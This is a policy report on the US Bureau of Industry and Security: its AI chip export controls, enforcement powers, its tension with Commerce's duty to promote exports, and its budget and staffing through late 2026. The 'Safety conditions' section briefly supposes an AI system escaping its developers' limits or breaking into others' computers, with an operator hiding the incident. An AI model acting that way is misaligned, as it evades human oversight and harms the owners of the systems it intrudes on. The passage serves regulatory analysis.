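# The Bureau of Industry and Security: Its Capacity, Its Enforcement Record and Commerce's Duty to Promote Exports

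## The bureau that administers US chip export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the agency in the US Department of Commerce that controls exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Among these, advanced AI chips now get the most attention. The same chip can help train a model for drug discovery or for weapons design, and the hardware doesn't show which use the buyer intends. BIS decides which items need an export license, rules on license applications together with other departments, and pursues companies that ship without a required license. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, a guide for exporters, put the bureau's staff at about 500, responsible for items ranging from commercial aircraft to semiconductors.

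The bureau is part of the Commerce Department, which also works to increase American exports, mainly through its International Trade Administration, which helps American companies sell abroad. The government moved export control and export promotion into separate agencies in the 1980s, but both agencies still report to the Secretary of Commerce.

### How the bureau is organized

An Under Secretary heads BIS. The U.S. Code also provides for two Assistant Secretaries under the Under Secretary, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Their posts correspond to the bureau's two older arms.

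Export Administration's officers review license applications, write the regulations and negotiate with other governments over common controls. Export Enforcement handles investigations and penalties. Its special agents can carry firearms, execute warrants and make arrests, and it also advises exporters, universities and banks on how to comply. A May 2026 copy of BIS's list of officials shows David Peters as the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement.

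The bureau added a third office in fiscal year 2022, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services. It examines whether hardware, software or services coming into the United States from a foreign adversary could let that country spy on or sabotage American networks. In January 2025, for instance, BIS barred certain sales and imports of internet-connected cars that contain specific Chinese or Russian components. *Export Controls* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, treats this mission as distinct from export control. Figures for the whole bureau therefore include money and staff that do not help trace missing chips.

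### Licenses, conditions, lists and checks

A license is government permission to export, reexport or transfer a controlled item. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and a transfer is a change in the item's user or use within one foreign country. Many items need no license. Whether a shipment needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can each recommend a decision on an application, and BIS then approves the application, denies it or returns it without action. According to GAO, BIS processed 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023.

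A license condition is a requirement attached to a license, such as a limit on who may use the item. Officials in the other departments told GAO that they put considerable effort into wording conditions and regard them as critical. They tend to add conditions when technology is going to China, or to countries that make aerospace parts for China. A condition lets the government approve a sale it might otherwise refuse, but someone must then check whether the buyer is complying for as long as the condition applies.

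Exporters need a license to send controlled items to foreign parties on the Entity List, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. Officials can add a party when they reasonably believe that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or that it poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Several departments take part in decisions to add and remove names. BIS added 465 parties in fiscal year 2023, compared with 185 ten years earlier.

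An end-use check is a visit or inquiry abroad to confirm who receives a controlled item and what they use it for. BIS can conduct a check before it grants a license, to see whether the buyer is real and reliable, or after the goods ship, to see whether they are at the location listed in the paperwork. Export control officers, who are BIS officials posted abroad, carry out many of these checks and work with the host government. The bureau counted 1,509 checks in fiscal year 2023. That figure covers all dual-use items in all countries, and AI chips are a small part of it.

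### What the law lets the bureau do

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises them by writing and enforcing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The definition of "dual-use" in the U.S. Code (2021), where ECRA is codified, is a little wider than the everyday one because it covers uses in terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and law enforcement as well as military uses.

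The act lets the government control exports, reexports and transfers by Americans and foreigners. It also covers some activities by Americans anywhere in the world that involve no shipment, such as support for missile programs or, since a 2022 amendment, for foreign military, security or intelligence services. The Secretary of Commerce may keep lists of controlled items and of dangerous foreign parties, and may tell a single company by letter that a particular sale needs a license. The Secretary may also impose license conditions on American and foreign persons, suspend or revoke licenses, and demand any information needed to run the system. Enforcement agents can subpoena records, seize goods and work undercover.

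The law allows heavy penalties for violating export controls. A person who does so willfully faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. For a civil violation, the U.S. Code sets a maximum penalty of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an illegal sale of $500 million worth of chips could bring a fine of up to $1 billion. BIS can also bar a company from exporting controlled items.

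The foreign direct product rules extend American export law furthest, to goods made abroad. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose main equipment is itself such a product. A processor that a Taiwanese plant etches with American machines can therefore fall under the EAR without ever entering the United States. Whether a particular transaction then needs a license again depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. BIS gathered these rules into one section of the EAR in February 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). Later that year, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS applied the version it had written for the Chinese company Huawei to listed Chinese organizations in advanced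 computing.

ECRA exempts most of the bureau's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. BIS can therefore issue many rules without a public comment period and withdraw them just as quickly. Opponents also have much less room to sue. But Congress allowed export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and told the government to keep evaluating their effect on American competitiveness. The statute itself therefore requires the government to consider commercial interests, apart from Commerce's duty to promote exports.

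### Chip controls from October 2022 to November 2026

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits in October 2023. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and some high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, but in May 2025, under a new administration, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The government also changed course on individual chips. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again that summer, and in December 2025 President Trump said that China could buy the stronger H200. In September 2025 BIS extended its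 list-based controls to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the change about a month later. The latest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It covers Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centers abroad, adds license requirements for several more countries, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

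That last rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout to mean artificial intelligence. Executive Order 14434 replaced "artificial intelligence" with this term in government documents, so an "SI chip" is an AI chip.

### Safety conditions

The main purpose of all these chip rules is to deny computing power to adversaries, above all China. A safety condition, by contrast, is a requirement, tied to having or using advanced chips, that aims to limit dangers from AI itself. Examples are requirements to test models, report incidents, or protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

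Suppose a company in an allied country wants 20,000 American chips for a data center that no Chinese company owns any part of or rents time on. To deny China computing power, BIS would want to know that the chips arrived, that they are still in the building, and who the customers are. If the answers are satisfactory, BIS would not need to know what the customers compute for that purpose.

Suppose the license carries a safety condition that requires the operator to tell BIS within three days if an AI system running on the chips escapes its developers' limits or breaks into someone else's computers. An operator that hides such an incident loses its license and gets no more chips. The buyer is still friendly and the chips have not moved, but BIS now has to learn about an event inside the software, which an inspector counting racks would never see. The people who know about the event stand to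 lose by reporting it. The duty to report also lasts as long as the machines run, whereas a decision to deny chips is largely complete once BIS has settled who gets them.

The word "loses" also needs qualifying. BIS can revoke a license and refuse the next one, and ECRA makes it unlawful to service an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it, so the operator could be cut off from repairs and replacements as well as new chips. But Commerce is unlikely to seize 20,000 processors from a building in another country. The threat is to future supply, so it is strongest against a buyer that wants to keep growing.

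The power to attach conditions and demand information looks broad enough to cover such a duty, but the statute's purposes support it less clearly. Congress listed weapons proliferation, terrorism, hostile military programs and activities undertaken "specifically to cause" disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI system that does damage by accident fits none of these well. A safety condition would probably have to rest on the broader purposes of carrying out US foreign policy or meeting international commitments, and a company that objected to the condition would challenge that basis.

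The November 2026 rule already does something similar in form. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data center vets its customers. If the data center cannot or will not supply enough information, that raises a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. So a foreign operator may already have to disclose who its customers are and who owns them to get American chips, but not how those customers' models behave.

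Whether BIS could credibly administer safety conditions on allied countries and American companies depends on four questions. The bureau's record on ordinary chip controls is the best available evidence on each.

- Can the bureau find out what is happening? A smuggled chip leaves shipping records and an empty rack. An unreported AI incident may leave nothing outside the operator's own logs.
- Can it decide on the merits? Other departments advise on licenses, and the White House can step in over everyone's head. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Pressure to sell is a separate problem. Timura and Toussaint advise exporters that they may win approvals once out of reach by tying a sale to the administration's wish to see the world adopt American AI technology.
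- Can it punish? The legal maximums are high, but a maximum deters only if companies expect BIS to find violations and to impose something near it, including on large American firms and on companies in friendly countries.
- Does it keep its rules long enough for others to rely on them? An ally that sets up an incident-reporting office, or a company that rebuilds its security to meet a condition, is spending money on the assumption that the condition will still exist in a few years. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before BIS dropped it. The rule on companies owned by listed parties took effect on one day's notice, and BIS suspended it after trade talks between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

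## Commerce's duty to promote exports

Some of the pressure on BIS to approve sales comes from the law. Commerce's duty to promote exports is much older than the bureau, and Congress has also written part of that duty into export control law.

### The duty in law

In 1903 Congress gave the new Department of Commerce and Labor the "province and duty" to "foster, promote, and develop the foreign and domestic commerce" of the United States, along with its mining, manufacturing and fishing industries. The sentence remains in the U.S. Code (2022) with a few cuts, including shipping and transport, which Congress removed in 1981. It applies to the whole Commerce Department and has no exception for the officials who control exports.

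ECRA's policy section, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense), also ties national security to commerce. It states that national security depends on American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing, and that this leadership "requires that United States persons are competitive in global markets." Officials must therefore evaluate competitiveness and use the results in setting controls, "to avoid negatively affecting such leadership." The act thus treats lost sales as a security problem in themselves, not only as a commercial loss to weigh against security.

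In the same section Congress called for preserving the country's "qualitative military superiority" and for strong powers of monitoring and investigation. It didn't rank these goals. The final paragraph lets the government use its powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it, but few decisions about a shipment can further all of them. Officials can therefore use the same section to justify approving a doubtful sale, by citing competitiveness, or refusing it, by citing military superiority.

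Promoting American industry can also mean refusing an export license. Under the licensing section of the U.S. Code, applicants must disclose whether an export would allow significant production abroad of items that matter to the US defense industrial base, and BIS must refuse a license if the sale would significantly harm that base. For example, selling a chipmaking machine abroad helps the company that builds it but may hurt the American factories that compete with the buyer.

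The clause about "full consideration" of the economy is older than ECRA. Jere Morehead, a law professor who had prosecuted export cases for the Justice Department, quoted nearly the same words from the Export Administration Act of 1979 in *Export Controls: Who's Policing the Enforcers* (1988). Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, date the first attempt at a balance to 1969, when Congress replaced the Export Control Act with an Export Administration Act. They take the change of name as a sign of the new emphasis. When Congress passed ECRA in 2018, it put "control" back into the title but kept the clause.

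### The separation of 1985–87

For much of the twentieth century, one office both promoted and controlled exports. According to the International Trade Administration's *Brief History*, Congress set up the agency's forerunner in 1912 to develop markets for American manufacturers, and the office reorganized around defense needs and export controls in 1941 before returning to promotion after the war. The International Trade Administration dates from January 2, 1980, and took over Commerce's programs for export promotion, export control and trade policy. *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1979*, which led to the new agency, lists export controls among ordinary trade functions, between antidumping duties and aid to firms and communities hurt by trade.

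Within a few years many in Congress wanted to change this. The Soviet military was using Western technology, some of it obtained legally, and critics blamed Commerce. *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, attributed the department's "generally poor record" to an "inherent institutional conflict" between promoting exports and licensing them. Another Heritage Foundation author wanted an independent agency or, failing that, a larger role for the Defense Department in reviewing exports.

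Senators proposed several remedies in 1983, which the Senate Banking Committee described in a report now in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Export Administration* folder. Jake Garn, William Proxmire and more than a dozen others proposed an independent Office of Strategic Trade. John Heinz, and separately Sam Nunn and Lawton Chiles, wanted to move enforcement from Commerce to the Customs Service.

Congress settled on a smaller change. *Public Law 99-64* (1985) created an Under Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, with two Assistant Secretaries, starting on October 1, 1986. It gave Customs enforcement at the ports and most enforcement abroad, while Commerce kept enforcement in the rest of the country and the checks on foreign buyers. The Defense and State Departments could review regulations on national security grounds before Commerce issued them, but could not block them. On October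 1, 1987, Commerce moved export control out of the International Trade Administration and into a new Bureau of Export Administration, now called BIS.

The 1985 law that gave export control its own Under Secretary was partly a response to worry about Soviet weapons, but it was also meant to make life easier for exporters. Wallerstein and Snyder write that by then there was "undeniable" evidence, though largely anecdotal, that American companies were losing customers because US controls were stricter than those of other members of CoCom, the committee through which Western allies coordinated their controls. So Congress used the law to try to end licensing for less advanced items going to those allies. The law also required Commerce to report the cost to exporters whenever it proposed to change its regulations.

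It isn't clear that the separation cured the conflict, or that the conflict was the main problem. Morehead thought the 1985 changes were inadequate, but he blamed the division of export control among Commerce, State and Defense, and wanted one independent agency to handle all of it. If he was right, moving only the bureau out of Commerce would leave the main problem in place. In 1995, when Congress was considering a proposal to move the bureau to a new trade body, GAO officials also told Congress that the bureau would lose standing in disputes with Defense and State.

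Some export promotion also returned to the bureau. When Commerce gave the bureau its present name in 2002, Under Secretary Kenneth Juster said its work went beyond licensing and enforcement. In FreightWaves' *U.S. Commerce Department Renames BXA*, he listed among its services "defense trade advocacy", which means helping American defense companies win foreign orders.

### One Secretary over both

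The U.S. Code's section on the *Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security* assigns the Under Secretary "all functions of the Secretary" under ECRA, wording that Congress added in 2019. In 1985, Congress had given the post only the functions that a lower official already held, plus any the Secretary chose to delegate. The newer wording gives the Under Secretary a firmer claim to these functions. But the Under Secretary still reports to the Secretary, who also chairs the Trade Promotion Coordinating Committee, a group of agencies that must produce a National Export Strategy every year.

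Accounts differ on how the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, uses this authority. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a spring 2026 Bloomberg story carried by TTNews, cites several anonymous people familiar with the matter who said that he often demands the final word and has delayed chip licenses. Another anonymous source, familiar with the bureau's operations, called the account of his involvement false. If the first account is right, Lutnick has delayed some exports despite his department's duty to promote them, which the critics of the 1980s would not have predicted.

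Officials also move between the International Trade Administration and BIS. Jeffrey Kessler, the current Under Secretary in charge of BIS, was an Assistant Secretary at the International Trade Administration in Trump's first term, in the unit that handles antidumping cases. Nazak Nikakhtar, another Assistant Secretary there in the same years, also filled in as head of BIS.

### The American AI Exports Program

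President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by Executive Order 14320 on July 23, 2025. He told the Secretary of Commerce to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages for sale abroad, which include chips, servers, cloud services, AI models, security measures and applications. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to and the federal help it wants. The Secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the White House science office. The government can then support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomacy.

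The program relies on the President's authority over the departments and on federal agencies' existing lending powers, because it has no statute of its own. It does not exempt anyone from export controls, and Trump required the packages to comply with ECRA and BIS guidance. The International Trade Administration runs the program and began asking companies for their views on it in October 2025.

A selected package may therefore still need a license from BIS. Suppose Lutnick publicly selects a project that will send 50,000 chips to a data center abroad, and BIS agents then learn that a local partner may be passing chips on to China. The bureau would have to stop a project that its own Secretary had picked, perhaps after a federal agency had lent money to it. But officials would know more about the project than about an ordinary sale, because they would have met the companies, read the plans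 and acquired a lender's right to information. That could help a bureau that has trouble finding out what happens abroad.

So far the program's promoters have complained more about delay than about refusals. In the letter that Bloomberg reviewed, the Semiconductor Industry Association told Commerce that slow licensing would "undermine U.S. competitiveness and run counter to the administration's goals." The goal of promoting exports has not changed. On November 15, 2026, when BIS announced its restrictions on remote access to chips, it said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes."

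### The government's share of chip sales to China

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within U.S. limits on sales to China. In August 2025, after the government had agreed to allow H20 sales again, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and by November Nvidia was reporting hardly any H20 sales, so the agreement could not have raised much money.

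The legal basis for the payment arrangement was weak. Under ECRA, nobody may charge a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The government could argue that the companies volunteered to pay and that the payment was due on their sales rather than on their applications. But if a company gets its license because it agreed to pay, the payment is hard to separate from the "consideration" of its application. The Constitution also forbids Congress to tax exports. The two companies best placed to sue had little reason to do so, because they would have been challenging the terms on which they got their licenses.

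For the H200, the government moved the charge from exports to imports. When Trump cleared the chip for China on December 8, 2025, he said the United States would take 25 percent. In January 2026 BIS began to consider H200 applications case by case and required independent testing in the United States before shipment. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States before going to China. On January 14 Trump put a 25 percent duty on these imports, with exemptions for chips that stay in American data centers. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds.

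Although the company's payment is now formally a customs duty on an import, not a license fee or an export tax, in practice the company pays it because it is selling to China. The Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's other tariffs in February 2026, but those were imposed under a different statute, and the ruling did not affect Section 232.

BIS has a part in both steps. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, describes it as the agency that administers both export controls and Section 232 tariffs on products. On $1 billion of H200s the duty would be $250 million, which is close to the increase the White House requested for the bureau's entire fiscal year 2027 budget. BIS doesn't keep the duty, so a licensing officer gains nothing from approving a sale. The Secretary and the White House do have an incentive, because they can point to the revenue.

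Revenue took months to arrive. In spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, Nvidia had orders from China but had not sold any H200s there, apparently because of delays at BIS. By July, it had sold some.

Tom's Hardware reports that the export permissions Nvidia and the chipmaker Cerebras received in 2025 for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia required the buyers to match the deals dollar for dollar with investment in the United States. Officials had to negotiate each case separately.

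These deals show that the government can attach far-reaching terms to chip sales when it wants to, and a safety condition could be one of them. But a duty or an investment pledge gives officials a reason to approve a sale. A safety condition brings in no money and may lead the buyer to look elsewhere, so officials would find it easy to give up in the same negotiation.

### Government shares in chip companies

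On August 22, 2025, Intel agreed to sell the government just under 10 percent of its stock for $8.9 billion. The money came from awards Intel had won but not yet received. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories, provided $5.7 billion, and a program to make chips for the military provided the rest. Commerce holds the shares but took no board seat, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. Intel received the $5.7 billion by the end of August.

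Commerce relied on its control over the terms of the awards and on Intel's consent. Critics questioned whether it could turn subsidies into stock when Congress had written the act to pay for factories. In December 2025 the department also signed a letter of intent to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup that develops lasers for chipmaking machines, in return for a stake.

BIS regulates what Intel can export. In 2024, it revoked Intel's license to sell certain chips to Huawei. If the bureau made a similar decision now and Intel's share price fell by one dollar, the government's 433 million shares would lose $433 million on paper. Intel's competitors worry about applying for licenses to a department that owns part of their rival.

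How much this matters in practice is uncertain. The stake is passive, the officials who review licenses don't manage it, and the sums are small next to the federal budget. Evidence that the stake had changed a licensing decision would make the objection much stronger, but foreign governments may be suspicious even without such evidence. Intel warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could hurt its business abroad. If Commerce asked an allied country to accept safety conditions on American chips, that country would have similar grounds for suspicion, because the department owns part of a supplier.

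### The argument that promotion serves security

Supporters of wide sales argue that promoting exports also serves national security. American chipmakers spend part of their foreign earnings on developing the next generation of chips. Programmers who learn to work with American hardware tend to stay with it. A buyer whom the United States turns away may get computing power from Huawei instead, which then gains the revenue and the users. The threat to withhold replacements and repairs works only on a country that already runs American chips. On this view, the AI Exports Program is a security measure, and ECRA's language on competitiveness shows that Congress took a similar view.

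The argument that export controls can harm national security is at least forty years old. In the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Export Policy and National Security*, from the 1980s, a speaker warned that excessive control might be "more damaging in the long run to our technological position than slow leakage." The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* attributes a similar view to one side of the later debate, which held that when controls cost an industry market share, the damage to that industry can also harm national security.

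Wallerstein and Snyder cite a consultant's estimate for a National Academies panel that export controls cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. In some cases, strict controls also weakened the control system itself by encouraging others to do without American technology and to resist American rules. Foreign manufacturers began looking for non-American parts so that their products would not be subject to US law around the world. When the Reagan administration extended its ban on pipeline equipment for the Soviet Union to foreign companies, Britain and France passed laws to stop companies on their territory from complying.

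The second part of the argument is that officials need commercial knowledge to judge which sales to block. If they don't know that a comparable product is available elsewhere, they may ban a sale and only send the buyer to a competitor. The Senate Banking Committee made this point in 1983, when it urged Commerce and Defense to combine their expertise in assessing what foreign suppliers could offer. BIS also relies on companies to keep records and report suspicious customers, and it would probably get less help if it treated them as opponents. GAO officials told Congress in 1995 that licensing had always involved "a careful balancing of national security, foreign policy, and commercial interests."

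This is a good case for selling to allies, and for selling chips that other suppliers can match. It is weaker for China, because sales would give China the computing power that the rules exist to deny it, and its government is working to replace American chips anyway. Much also depends on the quality of foreign alternatives, which changes from year to year, and the companies that know the most about it want to sell.

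The argument also doesn't justify the revenue deals or the shares. If selling the H200 to China serves American security, it does so without a 25 percent duty. The duty raises the cost of the sale, which makes Huawei's chips more attractive.

Exporters also need effective enforcement of export controls, because violations can set back efforts to relax them. The National Academies panel's report had built support for looser controls. Two months after its publication, the press revealed that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had illegally sold the Soviet Union an advanced machine tool. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the affair ended any serious thought of loosening controls under Reagan.

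### Mixed signals

Former officials describe confusion inside the bureau more than leniency. Kate Koren left BIS in January 2026 and is now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In an August 2026 NPR story, which ran as WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags*, she dated the trouble to the October 2025 meeting between Trump and Xi, after which the administration rolled back some of its stricter controls. In her view, the government could commit itself fully to national security or concentrate on promoting American business and access to markets. She said licenses are taking longer because the leadership is "unsure of the direction." She also blamed heavy staff turnover, so her account doesn't settle how much of the delay comes from the conflicting aims.

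One current and two former employees, speaking anonymously, told NPR that Kessler screened every application himself because he feared making a wrong decision. The current employee could see "no good pattern" in what Kessler was looking for. Without one, neither companies trying to comply with the rules nor those trying to evade them can predict his decisions.

Nikakhtar views the same approach more favorably. She told Bloomberg that Kessler was right to abandon the Biden administration's limits on chip sales by country and to set strict, confidential terms case by case, as in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. She said this had "threaded the needle." Confidential terms may well let officials ask more of each buyer. But because the terms are confidential, another government deciding whether to accept conditions on American chips can't find out what the Saudis and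 Emiratis agreed to.

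## Budget and staff

The federal fiscal year runs from October through September, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026. GAO reports that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, and that its annual appropriation from Congress roughly doubled over the same period to about $190 million, a 52 percent increase after inflation.

Much of this growth was outside export control, with 104 of the 182 new positions going to the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. Export Administration had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although in that time it took over the licensing of certain firearms from the State Department and had to write and apply new controls on Russia and on AI chips for China.

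Congress also gave BIS $22 million in 2022 to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the bureau used part of it to hire 57 temporary employees. It later moved 56 of them into vacant permanent positions, 30 in Export Administration and 26 in Export Enforcement. Even so, 52 of the 585 positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

### Applications per position

BIS processed 24,782 license applications in 2013, or about 114 for each of the 217 positions in Export Administration. In 2023 it processed 37,943, or about 174 for each of the 218 positions that GAO counted a year later. Applications per position therefore rose by just over half.

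The ratio understates the load on licensing officers because some of the 218 positions are vacant and others are held by people who write regulations, negotiate with other governments or investigate imports.

In another respect it overstates the increase, because it leaves out other requests that declined. Companies' requests for BIS to classify their products under its rules fell from 5,577 to 3,700, and reviews of which agency has authority over an item fell from 1,203 to 191. When these and requests to determine whether a transaction needs a license are included, the load rose by a third, from about 156 requests per position to about 208.

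More seriously, the ratio doesn't measure how long each application takes. An application to send rifle scopes to a dealer in Canada counts the same as one to send 50,000 AI chips to a new company in the Gulf. If 1,000 applications a year came to need 40 hours of work each instead of four, they would take 36,000 more hours, or about 20 people working full time, and the ratio wouldn't change.

### The missing workforce plan

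GAO similarly criticized the bureau's own figures. BIS tracks how many applications, listings and checks it completes, but the figures it gave the auditors did not include the time or staff each task takes. Without that information, BIS can't work out how many licensing officers a new rule will require.

BIS last assessed its whole workload in 2016. The assessment covered how long tasks take, and officials meant it to guide budgets from fiscal 2018 through 2022, but GAO found no mention of it in those years' budget requests. Officials couldn't explain what had happened to it because the employees who had worked on it had left. A contractor later estimated staffing needs for the new technology office, but not for licensing or enforcement.

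In March 2024 BIS produced a document that called for more enforcement and technical experts. Officials told GAO that they had used a staffing model to reach the numbers, but they didn't give the auditors the model. They also said that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next annual request. That is a fair complaint, because BIS doesn't know its budget from one year to the next, but a long-term plan would also help it argue for steadier funding. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation in June 2025 that it write one.

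### The 2025 freeze and the 2026 budget

In 2025 the administration froze $20 million of the $191 million Congress had enacted for BIS, leaving about $171 million. In *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter described a bipartisan outcry over proposed cuts at the bureau and wrote of an "administrative ruse".

In May 2025 the same administration asked for a 59 percent increase in the bureau's budget, to $303 million, for fiscal 2026. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) set aside $106 million of this for 226 enforcement positions and $6 million for 19 specialized engineers.

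House appropriators offered the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025). Three days later, Senate appropriators approved only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Congress settled on $235 million, 23 percent more than the year before but much closer to the Senate's figure.

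### Departures since 2024

The bureau lost staff while its budget grew. A Bloomberg story carried by TTNews in spring 2026 gives two counts, based on different methods. The first, from the federal Office of Personnel Management, shows 101 fewer employees at BIS than in 2024. That is a drop of 19 percent, which implies a fall from about 530 people to about 430. The starting figure is consistent with GAO's count of 533 filled positions at the end of fiscal 2024.

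The second count is Bloomberg's own and covers only Export Administration. Reporters started from the 218 employees in the March 2024 budget request, looked for departures in LinkedIn profiles, on the bureau's website and through interviews, and found that nearly a fifth had left. The count can miss people without public profiles and doesn't subtract new hires, so it measures lost experience better than current staffing.

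Ten of the twelve most senior jobs in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once. At least 13 officials at director level or above had left, including the director in charge of semiconductor licenses. Nine of them had worked at the bureau for a decade or longer. Sources also told Bloomberg that at least 15 licensing officers had left.

The bureau also lost about half of the roughly 85 people in its technology office, according to one source. That would mean much of the growth GAO recorded there was gone within two years. Several people said that the International Policy Office, which worked on export controls with allied governments, had no staff left. BIS would have to rebuild that office before it could negotiate safety conditions with those governments.

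A source close to the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked, and that BIS aimed to add 100 people by July 2026. That would restore nearly all the lost headcount, but new licensing officers would lack a ten-year veteran's knowledge of which buyers and middlemen to distrust.

### Tariff investigations

Export Administration also runs the investigations that can lead to tariffs under Section 232, the law behind the duty on H200 chips. In Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a law firm counted 12 new investigations since January 2025, which it called a record. They range from copper and timber to drones and medical equipment. Once a tariff is in place, companies can ask BIS to add products to it or exempt products from it.

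It is unclear how many of the 218 positions this work occupies, but it draws on the same unit and its leadership. Two of the directors who left had overseen the tariff analysis. The work also involves a different relationship with industry. An official investigating imports of chipmaking equipment is partly asking how to help American manufacturers, while an official reviewing an export license may have to block a sale by one of those manufacturers.

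### The fiscal 2027 request

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July 14 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler (2026) said enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. He wanted to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement positions from 299 to 669.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) breaks down the request for 448 new positions. Of these, 370 are for enforcement: 290 agents, 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases, and 23 support staff. The 370 appear to include 40 export control officers. The remaining positions are for 38 engineers and 40 people to work on tariff investigations. The request implies that BIS now has funding for about 630 positions.

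| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Funded positions | Enforcement positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | about $93 million | 403 | 171 |
| 2024 | about $190 million | 585 | 247 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | about 630 | 299 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | 1,077 | 669 |

More than four-fifths of the additional money would go to enforcement. Kessler's $20 million budget for the tariff program is also larger than the $11.7 million he wants for engineers and technical experts.

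### What Congress has done with the request

Congress had not enacted a fiscal 2027 budget for BIS as of early December 2026, but appropriators in both chambers had proposed most or all of the increase. The House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 on May 13 to approve a Commerce funding bill with the full $450 million for BIS, according to *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). Under the text in *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), BIS would have no deadline for spending $180 million of that, which would give it more time to hire the hundreds of people it would need.

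The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft dated November 12, provides $414.2 million, of which $94 million would not expire. The House and Senate are therefore much closer than they were over the 2026 budget. In April, ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, published a letter urging appropriators to fund the whole increase.

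BIS is operating under a stopgap law that largely keeps agencies at their 2026 funding levels and expires on December 11. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that by November 24 the House had passed only three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January, which gives them a reason to delay the bills until then.

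Another stopgap is the most likely outcome. The White House budget office has sent Congress a list of exceptions for one that would run through March 31, Akin reported on December 3 in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The exceptions Akin mentions include NASA's moon program, submarines and missile defense, but not BIS. If the bureau gets no exception, it will have to put off most of the new hiring until at least spring, halfway through the fiscal year. Without any new funding law, agencies would face their third funding lapse this year, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026).

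### Next to Nvidia and the International Trade Administration

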